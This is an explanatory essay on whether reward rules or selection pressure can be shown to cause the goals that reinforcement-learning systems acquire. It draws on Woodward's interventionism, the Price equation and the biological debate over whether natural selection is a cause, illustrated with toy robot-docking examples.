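# Can training selection pressure be shown to cause an AI system's learned goals?

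## What it means to say that training caused a goal

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. After enough of this training, programs sometimes seem to have a goal. A simulated robot that earned reward for ending each day at its charging dock may, after training, head for the dock from almost anywhere. People then say that the reward gave the robot this goal, or, in a phrase from evolutionary biology, that "selection pressure" did. Both are causal claims that are hard to check. The claim about selection has an added difficulty, because philosophers of biology have argued for more than two decades over whether selection is a cause at all.

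### Behaviour, reward, update

What training adjusts is a policy, a rule that takes in a situation and gives a probability to each available action. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and its weights, a very long list of adjustable numbers, settle what those probabilities are. Training goes round a loop. The policy acts: the robot drives down a corridor, or a language model writes an answer. The reward rule, which is the function or procedure that assigns reward to behaviour, returns a number. It may be a line of code that checks whether the robot has reached the dock, or a second network that estimates how people would rate the answer. Then comes the update, in which the algorithm changes the weights. In one of the simplest versions the change is

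Δθ = α (r − r̄) ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights and Δθ for the change in them. The policy took action a in situation s, and πθ(a | s) is the probability it gave to that action. The reward is r, and r̄ is a benchmark such as the average reward so far. The expression ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and α is a small positive number that sets the step size. The update makes an action more probable if it earned more than the benchmark and less probable if it earned less.

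The reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier on the update, and the policy need not receive it as an input. Because the policy uses the same weights in every situation, an update made after the robot drives down one corridor also slightly changes what it does in other corridors. Any general disposition that training produces is the result of many such changes.

Large language models have already been trained before they enter this loop. The *persona selection model*, a theory from the AI company Anthropic of why modern training tends to produce humanlike assistants, starts from pretraining, a first phase in which a network learns to predict what comes next in news articles, code, forum conversations and other documents. Anthropic calls a network that has had only this training a "base model". To continue a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?", the network needs some grasp of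 arithmetic, and to continue a realistic dialogue, it needs some grasp of how people with various aims talk. A base model may therefore already contain dispositions that resemble goals before it receives any reward. *From personas to intentions*, a research post on inferring what AI systems aim at, agrees with Anthropic's theory that, as a first approximation, later training selects and refines a fairly stable persona that pretraining supplied.

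If that is even partly right, finding a goal in a finished model does not show whether the reward produced the goal, strengthened it or merely failed to remove it.

A learned goal is an acquired disposition that steers behaviour towards an outcome and keeps doing so when circumstances change. Suppose the robot always turns left at the second junction and so reaches its dock. This behaviour could come from a mere habit of turning left or from a disposition to reach the dock. If the left-hand corridor is blocked, a robot with only the habit pushes against the barrier, while a robot with the goal goes round. Nobody can test every circumstance. *From personas to intentions* points out that when there are very many possible states, one cannot list them all and check how much the system values each. The paper therefore used grid worlds, which are small maps made of squares, and combined behavioural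 tests with analysis of the network's internals. Ascribing a learned goal to a policy is a claim about what it would do in situations it has not yet met, and the causal question is what produced that disposition.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes one way to reason from selection to such dispositions. The method starts with a cognitive pattern, which is a part of the system's internal computation that influences its choices, and works out which actions the pattern would lead the system to choose. It then uses a diagram of causes and effects to trace how much those actions help the pattern keep its influence once the system is in use. The more they help, the more strongly training selects the pattern. This is a sensible way to form a prediction, but a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model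 leaves out more concrete paths by which motivations can arise. A pattern that would do well under selection might have arisen by one of those paths, and finding out whether it did requires a standard for what counts as a cause.

### What an intervention is

Interventionism, an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward did most to develop, offers such a standard: X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability. This definition depends on what counts as an intervention, because many ways of changing X would give misleading results. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) set four conditions that I, the process that changes X, must meet to count as an intervention. In training, X is the reward rule, Y is the learned goal, and I might be an engineer's edit to the reward code.

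1. I changes the value of X, and the change in X is entirely due to I. This presupposes that the same individual could have a different value of X. Woodward suspects that we have no coherent idea of turning a raven into a kitten, and if so there is no intervention on a variable "animal" with the values trout, kitten and raven.
2. The causal claim under test implies that this change in X will change Y. If the claim is that reward for docking produced the dock goal, an edit that only raises the penalty for noise does not test it.
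3. I changes Y, if at all, only through X. A drug trial breaks this condition when patients learn that they are in the treatment group and hope alone helps them recover. A training experiment breaks it when the engineer who changes the reward rule also rewrites the instructions that the model reads. I must also leave the relations between Y and its other causes as they were, a requirement close to what philosophers call modularity.
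4. I does not correlate with other causes of Y. If the healthier patients get the drug, or the larger networks get the new reward rule, the comparison is worthless.

The bans on side routes and on correlation do not apply to causes that lie on the path from I through X to Y. If a drug cures patients by killing a bacterium, the bacterium's death will be correlated with the treatment, but this is not a flaw in the trial. Similarly, a new reward rule changes what the robot does, which changes the experience that later updates draw on. That altered experience is part of how the reward rule has its effect.

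Woodward's later formulation, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is stricter about X because it requires the intervention I to be the only thing that sets X, so that X no longer depends on its previous causes. It also states separately that no cause of I may affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Neither version mentions human beings, so a flood or a power cut would qualify if it met the conditions, as in what people call a natural experiment.

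The barometer is the standard illustration. Changes in atmospheric pressure cause storms and also move a barometer's needle, but the needle has no effect on the weather. Someone who doesn't know this notices that low readings go with storms and wonders whether the readings cause them. To test this, Woodward proposes using a random number generator that is causally independent of the pressure to decide whether to set the needle high or low, then nailing it in place. After enough repetitions, the association between readings and storms should disappear. Lowering the pressure to lower the reading would not be a valid test, because pressure affects storms independently of the needle. Moving the needle by hand whenever the pressure was low would not work either.

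The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation that distinguishes observing a value from setting it. Let B be a barometer's reading and S the occurrence of a storm. P(S | B = low) is the probability of a storm given that one observes a low reading, and it differs from P(S), the overall probability of a storm. P(S | do(B = low)) is the probability of a storm when someone sets the reading to low, and it equals P(S).

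Records of past training can mislead about what caused a goal. Suppose one company rewards caution and gets cautious assistants, while a rival doesn't reward caution and gets less cautious ones. The first company may also have filtered reckless material out of its pretraining documents. Its wish for a cautious product would then have led to both the rewards and the filtering, and the filtering could explain the assistants' caution. Randomly assigning reward rules to copies of a single base model would separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the filtering.

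How large an effect is can also be put in these terms. On the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry favours for cases that involve chance, the causal effect of changing X from x′ to x is a difference between two expected values:

E(Y | do(X = x), C) − E(Y | do(X = x′), C)

E is the expected value, C is the background circumstances, and Y is the share of rearranged buildings in which the robot still finds its dock. If robots trained with the docking reward find it in 90 per cent of these buildings on average, and robots trained without the reward find it in 30 per cent, the effect is 60 percentage points for the network, buildings and length of training used. If C included a different base model, the same change in reward might have a much smaller effect, or none.

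Woodward defines an intervention in causal terms, and he concedes that his account does not reduce causal claims to non-causal ones. Experimenters can still use the definition to test whether X causes Y without assuming the answer, because they need to know in advance only how I relates to X and how the other causes of Y are distributed. For example, an engineer can confirm that an edit changed the reward rule and left the rest of the code alone without having a view on whether rewards shape goals.

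### Natural selection and the Price equation

The idea of selection pressure draws on a second body of theory, that of natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes Darwin's account as requiring organisms that vary, variations that affect survival and reproduction, and offspring that inherit them. For example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, leave more young, and pass on the trait. In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin summarized the argument in three principles: individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable. "Natural selection" can mean this whole cycle or only the link between traits and reproductive success, with inheritance left to another part of the model. The dispute about whether selection is a cause concerns the narrower meaning.

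George Price, who published his equation in 1970, thought that selection reached well beyond biology. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, works through one of Price's examples, a shopper choosing apples. Three apples have quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the average in the shop is 0.5. The shopper takes the best one, and the average in the basket is 0.9, a rise of 0.4 through selection. If rough handling has meanwhile lowered every apple by 0.05, the total rise is only 0.35. Price's equation divides the change in just this way, into a part that goes with differential success and a part that comes from change in the items themselves. Slightly rearranged from the version in Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, it reads

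Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) / w̄ + E(wᵢ δᵢ) / w̄

Each member i of the parent population has a trait value zᵢ and a success wᵢ, which is the number of offspring or copies it leaves. The averages of these over the parents are z̄ and w̄, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait value from parents to offspring. The symbol δᵢ is the average trait value among i's offspring minus i's own value. E again means an average, here over all the parents. Cov is the covariance, the average of the products wᵢzᵢ minus the product of w̄ and z̄. It is positive when high trait values tend to go with high success.

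In an invented example, a program runs four robot policies and copies each according to its score. Two have the dock goal (trait value 1) and two lack it (trait value 0). The policies with the goal leave three copies each, and the others leave one each. Average success is (3 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2, and the average trait value is 0.50. The products wᵢzᵢ are 3, 3, 0 and 0, with an average of 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.5. The copies are exact, so every δᵢ is zero and the second term is zero. The average trait value therefore rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 0.50 to 0.75. Counting gives the same answer, since six of the eight copies have the goal.

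Suppose next that the two policies with the dock goal also brake at doorways, and that the other two do not. Braking then has the same trait values, 1, 1, 0, 0, so the equation gives the same covariance of 0.5 and the same rise of 0.25. The dock goal may have caused the extra copies. Braking may have caused them instead, by preventing collisions, or some other feature of the two networks may have produced both traits and the high scores. The equation yields 0.25 in every case, so it cannot be used to find out which trait caused the extra copies. Okasha and Otsuka call it "simply a statistical identity" and note that a covariance between trait and success may reflect a common cause. To learn more, one would have to build a policy that has the dock goal but does not brake. That policy should leave three copies if the goal alone matters, and one if braking alone matters. Biologists would say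 that there was selection *of* both traits, but selection *for* only a trait that caused the success.

The covariance term can also misstate how much selection contributed, whichever trait was responsible. Suppose copying is faulty, so that a third of the copies of any policy with the dock goal lose it. Of the six copies that should have the goal, four do, and the average stays at 0.50. The covariance term is still +0.25, and the second term is now −0.25. Without selection, if every policy left two copies with the same rate of faults, the average would have fallen to about 0.33. Copying by score therefore made a difference of about 0.17, which the covariance term overstates. Okasha and Otsuka derive the general result that the difference made by selection and the difference made by faulty transmission need not add up to the total change. The equation also does not supply the causal assumption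 that they say this comparison rests on, namely that a parent's success does not influence its trait value or how faithfully it transmits the trait.

Most reward training updates one network and copies nothing, so one may wonder whether the Price equation applies to it at all. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that it does. He rewrites the equation as

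Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

in which f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters θ, M rescales the step, b covers momentum and similar influences, and ξ is noise. For a population, M is the covariance matrix of the traits. As the population narrows towards a single set of parameters, the statistical slopes become gradients of the kind that training algorithms use. The kinship between evolution and learning is therefore closer than a loose metaphor. Frank is also clear that, at this stage, his law is a notational partition of change into parts, and rewriting an update in the notation of selection does not show what caused the resulting goal.

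The claim that selection pressure caused a goal raises two questions. The first is whether a particular reward rule made a difference to a particular learned goal, which an intervention on the reward rule could answer. The second is whether selection is itself a cause or only a summary of the many actions, rewards and updates that are the causes. *The Causal Structure of Natural Selection* (Pence, 2021) gives the usual names for the two positions in biology: causalists hold that selection is a cause, and statisticalists hold that it is a summary. *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection* (Matthen and Ariew, 2002) presents the statisticalist case with a comparison from finance, in which the expected return on an investment is a projection of its growth, not a cause of it. Answering one question does not settle the other. A statisticalist can accept that removing the docking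 reward would have left the robot without its goal, and a causalist can doubt that this reward rule made any difference to the goal if the network already had it before the first reward arrived.

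## Choosing the variable that is supposed to be the cause

An intervention must change a specific variable X, but "selection pressure" could refer to any of several. Suppose that pale and dark moths rest on pale bark, that birds spot and eat more of the dark ones, and that after some generations nearly all the moths are pale. The cause might be the difference in colour between the moths, or it might be the colour of the bark, since pale moths would have been easier prey on dark bark. It might also be natural selection, if that is a further process linking these colours to the change in the population. Reward training has the same ambiguity. Someone who says that selection pressure gave a robot its dock goal may mean the differences between policies (or between the actions that a single network tried), the reward rule that made some of them score well, or a further process distinct from both.

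An experimenter can easily change the moths or the bark. She can release only pale moths, so that colour no longer varies, or she can paint the trunks dark. It is much harder to say how she could change selection while leaving the moths, the birds and the bark as they are. Causalists can reply that selection consists in the moths' colours making a difference to survival in that wood, so painting the trunks changes it. Statisticalists conclude instead that there is nothing to change beyond the moths, the birds and the bark. A yes or no answer to "is selection a cause?" is therefore uninformative until the speaker has said which of these things she means by selection.

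Definitions of selection differ too. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* sorts them into two families. On a trait-centred definition, selection occurs when differences in some trait cause differences in reproductive success. On a fitness-centred definition, it requires differences in fitness, the overall ability to survive and reproduce that results from all the traits together. Jeler takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober a case where the two definitions disagree. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose disease kills 30 of every 100 animals of type A and predators kill 10, while for type B disease kills 10 and predators kill 30. Sixty of each type survive, so overall fitness is equal and there is no selection on the fitness-centred definition. There is selection on the trait-centred definition, because A is more vulnerable to disease and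 B is more vulnerable to predators.

The effects of a reward rule can cancel out in the same way. If the rule gives one point for docking and deducts one for the electricity used on the trip, policies with and without the dock goal earn the same total. Removing the deduction would immediately favour the goal, but someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the rule had no effect. Jeler prefers the trait-centred definition because of such cases. That definition is also more useful for claims about training, because it identifies particular things that an engineer can change.

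### What statisticalists deny

Statisticalists accept that a moth's colour affects whether birds eat it. In *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*, Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017) distinguish two things called selection. In "Darwinian selection", which they regard as causal, individual organisms survive and reproduce at different rates because of their own abilities. In "Modern Synthesis selection", named after the twentieth-century theory that joined Darwin's ideas to genetics, traits become more or less common because they have different growth rates. The equations of population genetics describe this second kind of change. Statisticalism claims only that these equations explain changes in the proportions of traits through statistical properties of trait types, without identifying the causes of those changes.

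Two papers from 2002 developed the position. Matthen and Ariew, who compared fitness to the expected return on an investment, distinguished an organism's "vernacular" fitness, the competitive advantage its traits give it, from the expected rate at which a trait's share will grow. They relied on Li's theorem, under which the average growth rate of a divided population rises in proportion to the variance of the growth rates within it. The theorem also applies to money. If half of someone's savings double each year and the other half stay flat, the total grows by a factor of 1.5 in the first year. Two thirds of the money is then in the doubling account, so the total grows by a factor of about 1.67 in the second year. The increase of about 0.17 equals the variance of the two growth factors, 0.25, divided by their mean, 1.5. This calculation doesn't depend on why one account grows faster.

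In the other paper, *The Trials of Life*, Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and Ariew held that adaptive change requires only a difference in expected fitness between types of trait. This condition is statistical and can hold whether or not the trait causes the success.

One of the four commitments that Walsh and colleagues later set out behind the view is that selection is a higher-order effect, a result of adding up what happens to individuals. They borrow an analogy from physics in which two particles fly apart and one rebounds off a wall. The centre of mass begins to move at that instant, although no signal has reached it from the particle, because its position simply follows from the positions of the two particles. Similarly, a drop of purple dye spreads through water although no molecule tends to move towards the clear side. More molecules leave the purple region than enter it only because more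 are there to begin with. There is no "diffusive force", and on this view there is no selective force either. The new share of pale moths follows from counting the moths that were born and the moths that died. Walsh and colleagues accept that a collective property can be a cause, as when the pressure of a gas bursts a balloon. But the bursting is a further event, whereas the change in the moths' proportions is just the births and deaths taken together.

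They also hold that trait fitness is primitive, meaning that it cannot be defined in terms of the actual individuals in a population. How fast a type grows depends on its members' average number of offspring, how much that number varies, the age at which they breed and the size of the whole population. As they admit, this alone would not make trait fitness indefinable, since these facts also depend on individuals. Their further argument treats a real population as a sample from the many populations that a model covers. Just as a fair coin and a biased one can each land heads five times in ten, two populations might contain exactly the same individual causes and yet differ in trait fitness. The coin example may work against them, because a biased coin differs physically from a fair one even when their tosses give the same result. A causalist can say that populations with different fitnesses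 must also differ in something physical, if only in what would have happened to their members under other conditions.

On this view, the equations are also "substrate neutral". They apply to competing investment portfolios or business practices as well as to bacteria, so they contain no information about predators, food or disease.

The last commitment, that selection is relative to a model, is the most serious challenge to causalism if it is right. Walsh and colleagues imagine ten organisms of type H and ten of type T. In a warm year each H leaves six offspring and each T leaves four; in a cool year the numbers are reversed. Six of the next eight years are warm, and H's share of the population rises from 50 to 84 per cent. A biologist may say that H was fitter over this period, averaging 5.5 offspring a year against T's 4.5, and that selection produced the rise. She may also say that warm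 and cool years are equally common in the long run, so the types are equally fit and the rise is drift, a chance departure from the expected change. The first description is useful for these eight years and the second for a typical eight-year stretch. Walsh and colleagues argue that if selection were a cause, there would have to be a fact about whether it was acting, and the two descriptions could not both be correct.

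The example looks less troubling to an interventionist. If someone controlled the weather and made four of the eight years warm and four cool, H's gains and losses would cancel exactly and its share would end at 50 per cent. So on either description, the surplus of warm years made the difference, given how the two types respond to temperature. Only whether to call this cause "selection" or "drift" still depends on the model.

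### The argument from subdividing a population

*A critical review of the statisticalist debate* (Otsuka, 2016) examines in detail a separate argument by Walsh that fitness cannot be a cause of evolution. The argument starts from Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation that holds in every part of a population reverses in the population as a whole. Walsh maintains that only mere correlations can reverse this way. If X causes an increase in Y in every part, he argues, it must do so in the whole, and he supports this with what Pearl calls the sure-thing principle. He then argues that fitness shows such reversals, using a model by the biologist John Gillespie in which types differ in how variable their numbers of offspring are.

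Suppose animals of type A always leave two young, while animals of type B leave none or five with equal probability, an average of 2.5. If we start with 1,000 of each, the next generation contains 2,000 young of type A and about 2,500 of type B, so B's share rises from 50 to about 56 per cent. We can also describe the same animals as 1,000 pairs, each with one A and one B. In half of the pairs B leaves no young, and in the other half it leaves five of the seven, a share of 71 per cent. B's average share across the pairs is therefore about 36 per cent. B is fitter if we treat the animals as one large population, but A is fitter if we treat them as a thousand small ones. Since drawing these boundaries does not affect the animals, Walsh concludes that fitness does not cause what happens to them.

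But the right boundaries in such a model depend on facts about the population. Suppose that each pair lives on an island with food for two adults, and that surplus young die at random. B's share across all the islands then falls to about 36 per cent. If all the animals instead share one territory with food for 2,000, B's share rises to about 56 per cent. If the pairs exist only on paper, the figure of 36 per cent is an average that counts a pair with two young as heavily as a pair with seven, and it predicts nothing about the population. Otsuka and three colleagues argued more generally in 2011 that biologists have to discover the size of an evolving population and cannot simply choose it.

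Walsh's premise is also doubtful. Robert Northcott replied that it holds only for causes whose effects add up. Many causes have opposite effects in different surroundings, as when a fertiliser helps a plant in wet soil but harms it in dry soil. Pearl's principle applies only if the action does not change how the population divides into parts. The argument from subdivision therefore fails, but it is still a useful warning for anyone who trains policies by making them compete, because the size of the group they compete in can determine which policies spread. Engineers can change the group size in the program and test its effect.

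### Manipulating selection and drift

In *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution*, Reisman and Forber (2004) give the causalist reply that fits most directly with interventionism. They argue that A is a cause of B if systematically manipulating A changes B. They conclude that selection and drift are both causes, because people can systematically manipulate them and doing so changes populations in different ways. Their evidence includes a fruit-fly experiment that Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky published in 1957 for other purposes.

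Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky set up twenty laboratory populations of flies in which two forms of a chromosome, Pikes Peak and Arrowhead, started out equally common. They founded ten populations with 4,000 flies each and ten with only 20 each, and let the small ones breed up to full size. About a year and a half later, Pikes Peak's share had fallen below half in all twenty. It ranged from roughly 20 to 35 per cent in the populations with large founding groups, and from roughly 16 to 47 per cent, about twice the spread, in those with small founding groups.

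Chance differences among the founding flies explain part of the extra spread. Twenty flies carry 40 copies of the chromosome, and a random draw of 40 from an evenly mixed stock typically misses an even split by about eight percentage points, compared with about half a point for 4,000 flies. Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky thought that the small groups also differed by chance in their other genes, so selection then brought the chromosome to a different frequency in each group.

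The experimenters changed the number of founders, and the spread of outcomes changed with it. This is strong evidence that the number of founders is a cause, but it is weaker evidence about selection than it may look. The general fall in Pikes Peak suggests that selection was acting in every cage, but the experimenters did not vary whatever made Arrowhead advantageous. Testing selection by the same method would require changing, say, the temperature or the food. A statisticalist can also ask why the result should be called a manipulation of drift when the experimenters changed the number of flies. *Can There Be Stochastic Evolutionary Causes?* (Forber and Reisman, 2007) acknowledges that someone who accepts the manipulation account may still doubt whether drift in particular is a cause, and it answers two challenges of this kind.

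Whether the experimenters manipulated drift depends on whether "drift" and "selection" name processes or their products. The philosopher Roberta Millstein takes them to be processes. She defines selection as a "discriminate sampling process", in which some organisms leave more offspring than others because of their physical differences. Drift is indiscriminate sampling, in which those differences don't affect the result. For example, birds sample discriminately when they pick out dark moths on pale bark. A storm that kills moths regardless of colour is a case of drift, even if it happens to kill mostly dark moths and so leaves the same product as the birds would. If selection is a process, one can say without circularity that it caused a trait to spread.

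Matthen and Ariew, in *Selection and Causation* (2009), define natural selection as evolution that is due to heritable variation in fitness. That definition names a product. Selection so defined includes the change in the population, and so it can no more cause the change than a man's being unmarried can cause him to be a bachelor. Otsuka accuses them of moving the goalposts, and points out that the biologist Ronald Fisher opened his classic book of 1930 with the sentence "Natural selection is not evolution". He has a point about usage. Still, the definition does some good, because it forces causalists to say which process they have in mind and how to change it without simply describing the outcome again. (Whether the process belongs to whole populations or only to individual organisms is a further quarrel among causalists.)

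### Otsuka's causal models

Otsuka tries to supply what a verbal definition of the process leaves out, namely a derivation of the evolutionary equations from explicit causal assumptions. In his simplest model a parent's genes affect its trait, the trait affects how many offspring it leaves, and the offspring receive copies of the genes, which affect their traits in turn. Other influences are independent of one another, and all effects are linear. Written with w for the number of offspring and z for the trait, the main assumptions are

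w = βz + e_w  and  z = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ + e_z

where xᵢ is the parent's i-th gene, αᵢ is the effect of that gene on the trait, and e_w and e_z collect the other influences. The coefficient β is the number of extra offspring that one more unit of the trait would cause. From these assumptions Otsuka derives the change in the average trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = (β / w̄) Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

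In the earlier example of four robot policies, two have the dock goal and leave three copies each, and two lack it and leave one each. If the goal causes the extra copies, β is 2. With exact copying, the sum reduces to the variance of the trait, 0.25, and average success is 2, so the share of policies with the goal rises by 2 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.25. The Price equation gives the same figure, but β measures how much success would change if someone changed the trait, which a covariance does not. Docking and braking at doorways may have the same covariance with success, even if β is 2 for docking and zero for braking.

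Biologists need such information even to predict what will happen. Suppose good soil makes some plants taller and also makes them produce more seed, while height itself brings no advantage. Height and seed production will then be correlated, but if the plants are taller because of the soil and not their genes, the next generation will be no taller. Otsuka cites Malte Andersson's 1982 field study of widowbirds as an example of how researchers deal with this problem. Andersson altered the length of the birds' tails and found that longer tails improved their chances of mating, which a correlation between natural tail length and mating could not have shown.

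The model also shows what it would mean to manipulate selection. Otsuka imagines lizards whose skin thickness affects their fitness by regulating body temperature. A change in climate changes β, the contribution of thick skin to reproductive success, and so alters the speed or direction of evolution. Another intervention removes the same number of offspring from every parent, regardless of skin thickness. This leaves β unchanged but lowers average success, which speeds up evolution. Likewise, deleting one copy from each of the four robot policies leaves them with two, two, none and none, and the share with the dock goal rises from 50 per cent to 100 instead of 75.

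Drift has identifiable causes too. With perfect inheritance, the variance of the change in the average trait is

Var(Δz̄) = Var(z) Var(w) / (N w̄²)

where N is the size of the population. Raising N from 20 to 4,000 divides this variance by 200 and the typical chance deviation by about 14, which is also the ratio between eight points and half a point in the founding of the fruit-fly populations.

Otsuka's derivation shows that causal assumptions are enough to yield the equations. He acknowledges that purely mathematical assumptions might also be enough, but thinks this very unlikely. In his view, the purely mathematical candidates, the Price equation and Li's theorem, do not predict anything, because using them requires already knowing how many offspring each parent left. Walsh and colleagues could reply that a model in which β stands for a cause is not a Darwinian model in their sense, and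 that they never said such models were non-causal. That reply would keep statisticalism technically true but narrow its scope, since Otsuka's derivation covers the breeder's equation, a standard tool for predicting how a population will respond to selection.

### Painting the trees and replacing the reward

The two camps disagree less about particular cases than their slogans suggest. In *Selection and Causation*, Matthen and Ariew grant that variation in camouflage causes a population to change. If someone paints the trees, different animals escape notice and the outcome changes. They deny that "natural selection" is an additional cause. Huneman (2011), in *Natural Selection: A Case for the Counterfactual Approach*, takes a position between the camps. He accepts that selection is not a further cause on top of the interactions between organisms, but holds that it consists in the causal relevance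 of traits to changes in their frequency.

Replacing a reward rule is much like painting the trees. The engineer leaves the starting policies alone and changes what succeeds. If she stops rewarding several robot policies for docking and starts rewarding them for clean floors, different policies will leave copies. Causalists will say she has changed the selection process, or β in Otsuka's terms. Statisticalists will say she has changed the circumstances that determine which policies leave copies, and that the statistics changed as a result. Both can accept that the reward rule caused the difference in outcome, provided her edit met the conditions for an intervention.

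The comparison is looser when training adjusts a single network. The moths were pale or dark before anyone painted a tree, and the paint affected only which of them survived. Training doesn't require a policy with the dock goal to exist already, because each update changes the one policy there is. But the reward rule is, if anything, easier to recognize as a cause here. The simplest update rule multiplies every change to the weights by the reward minus its benchmark. If the reward rule gave the same reward for every action, that difference would be zero once the benchmark had settled, and the weights would stop changing. A reward rule that distinguishes between actions therefore certainly affects the weights. It may not affect the learned goal, though, because many different settings of the weights might produce the same goal, and pretraining may have already put the goal there.

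A claim about training can thus avoid the word "selection". An engineer can say that replacing one reward rule with another, in copies of the same base model trained for the same length of time, raises the share of robots that go round a barrier to reach the dock. She has specified a change and its expected effect, and a statisticalist has no reason to object to a claim of that form. If she adds that selection pressure was a cause in addition to the reward rule and the policies' behaviour, she has to say what else she could change while keeping those two fixed. Lawrence Shapiro and Sober argue that this kind of demand can be unfair to higher-level causes, and their argument depends on what an experimenter may reasonably hold fixed.

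The camps also continue to disagree about explanation. Walsh and colleagues concede that, to explain why dark moths spread in industrial Birmingham, it may be enough to observe that birds ate fewer of them. But they think that explaining what these moths have in common with the dark squirrels that spread in North America requires a statistical explanation that leaves out the particular causes. Something similar may hold in training. A reward for docking, a penalty for flat batteries and a bonus for being easy to find in the morning might all lead to a dock goal, and someone may ask why. A reasonable answer is that, under each rule, the policies that docked scored higher. Statisticalists consider this a genuine explanation that cites no cause, while causalists consider it causal information in a general form, because it implies which changes to a rule would alter the result.

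## Identifying the goal and separating it from its correlates

To show that a docking reward gave a robot the goal of docking, an engineer must first show that the robot has that goal. Its record in training is poor evidence. If the dock always stood under the only bright lamp in the building, a robot seeking the lamp would drive the same routes and earn the same rewards as one seeking the dock. The engineer could tell them apart only by moving the lamp. The cause is also uncertain, because the robot may have earned its rewards through one trait while another merely accompanied it. The distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it addresses this second problem.

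### Green balls and small balls

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, returns to a toy that he first described in 1984. The toy contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls, along with several stacked disks, each with smaller holes than the disk above. When someone shakes it, the green balls settle at the bottom, because only they fit through the lowest holes. Since every small ball is green and every green ball is small, there has been selection *of* both traits. But there has been selection *for* small size alone, because a large green ball would have stayed at the top and a small red one would have dropped.

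The same distinction applies to organisms. Suppose that some insects in a wood are small and green, the others are large and red, and only small insects fit into cracks where birds can't reach them. After some generations nearly all the insects are small and green, although being green never helped any of them survive. According to *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008), there is selection of a trait if individuals with it have higher average fitness than individuals without it, and selection for a trait if having it *causes* organisms to survive and reproduce better.

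The four robot policies from the earlier example had the insects' problem, since the two with the dock goal were also the two that braked at doorways. Suppose the engineer now builds a set in which the traits vary independently, and finds that the policies leave these numbers of copies:

| Policy | Dock goal (z) | Brakes at doorways (y) | Copies (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 |
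| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The dock goal's covariance with the number of copies is still 0.5. For braking, the products of trait and copies are 3, 0, 1 and 0, which average 1, so the covariance is 1 − (2 × 0.5) = 0. Half of the policies braked before the copying, and half still do after it. If braking had determined the number of copies instead, the last column would have read 3, 1, 3, 1, and the covariance would have been 0 for the dock goal and 0.5 for braking.

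A covariance of zero in a balanced set doesn't prove that a trait has no effect. Suppose policies with both traits or neither leave 3 copies each, and policies with only one trait leave 1. Both covariances are zero, but the dock goal helps policies that brake and harms those that don't. The engineer would have to look at the four cases separately to see this. She must also have assigned the traits herself. If she instead searched for existing policies that dock without braking, they might share a third feature that explains their success, such as a better map of the building.

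### Can selection tell two traits apart?

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that the theory of natural selection gives no basis for the idea of selection for a trait. One of their examples is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. In a population where some animals have hearts and others have none, the animals that pump blood are exactly the ones that thump. Biologists nevertheless say that there was selection for pumping but not for thumping. Sober reconstructs Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument against this claim as follows.

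1. If there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, then certain claims about what would have happened are true, such as that silent pumps would have spread and useless thumpers would not.
2. Such claims can be true only if a mind was doing the selecting or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on the creature and its surroundings.

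It follows that there was no selection for one trait rather than the other.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that critics have misread them. In their replies in the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, they call it "preposterous" to deny that one of two linked traits can be the cause of fitness while the other is not, and they accept that scientists can find out which by suppressing one trait at a time. Their objection is to the theory of natural selection. A scientist can run an experiment, dissect an animal or ask a breeder what he was breeding for, but nobody does this in the wild. There, they say, the outcome depends only on how strongly traits correlate with fitness, and the heart's thumping correlates with fitness exactly as strongly as its pumping does.

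This is hard to reconcile with what they concede. Sober points out that "selection for pumping" just means that pumping caused animals to leave more young, so anyone who accepts that fact has already accepted the selection claim, and nothing further is needed to pick out the right trait. He also argues that a causal claim can imply something about other possible worlds and still be about the actual one. "She fell because she slipped" describes a real slip and a real fall, even if it implies that she would have stayed upright on a dry floor. For anyone who insists on laws, he offers Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio. In a population of any species, if mating is random and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, a surplus of males produces selection for having daughters.

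Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that a definition can't explain anything. If "selected for" means "causes reproductive success", then it is uninformative to say that a trait causes reproductive success because it was selected for. The objection would work if biologists were trying to explain why hearts help. But they are usually trying to explain why hearts are common, and the fact that pumping helped earlier generations survive does explain that. Their doubts about a single law covering all adaptations may be better founded, since such a law would need a separate entry for every kind of creature and environment. But Sober doesn't need a single law. Geneticists can disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both, and learn which one matters without a general theory of adaptation.

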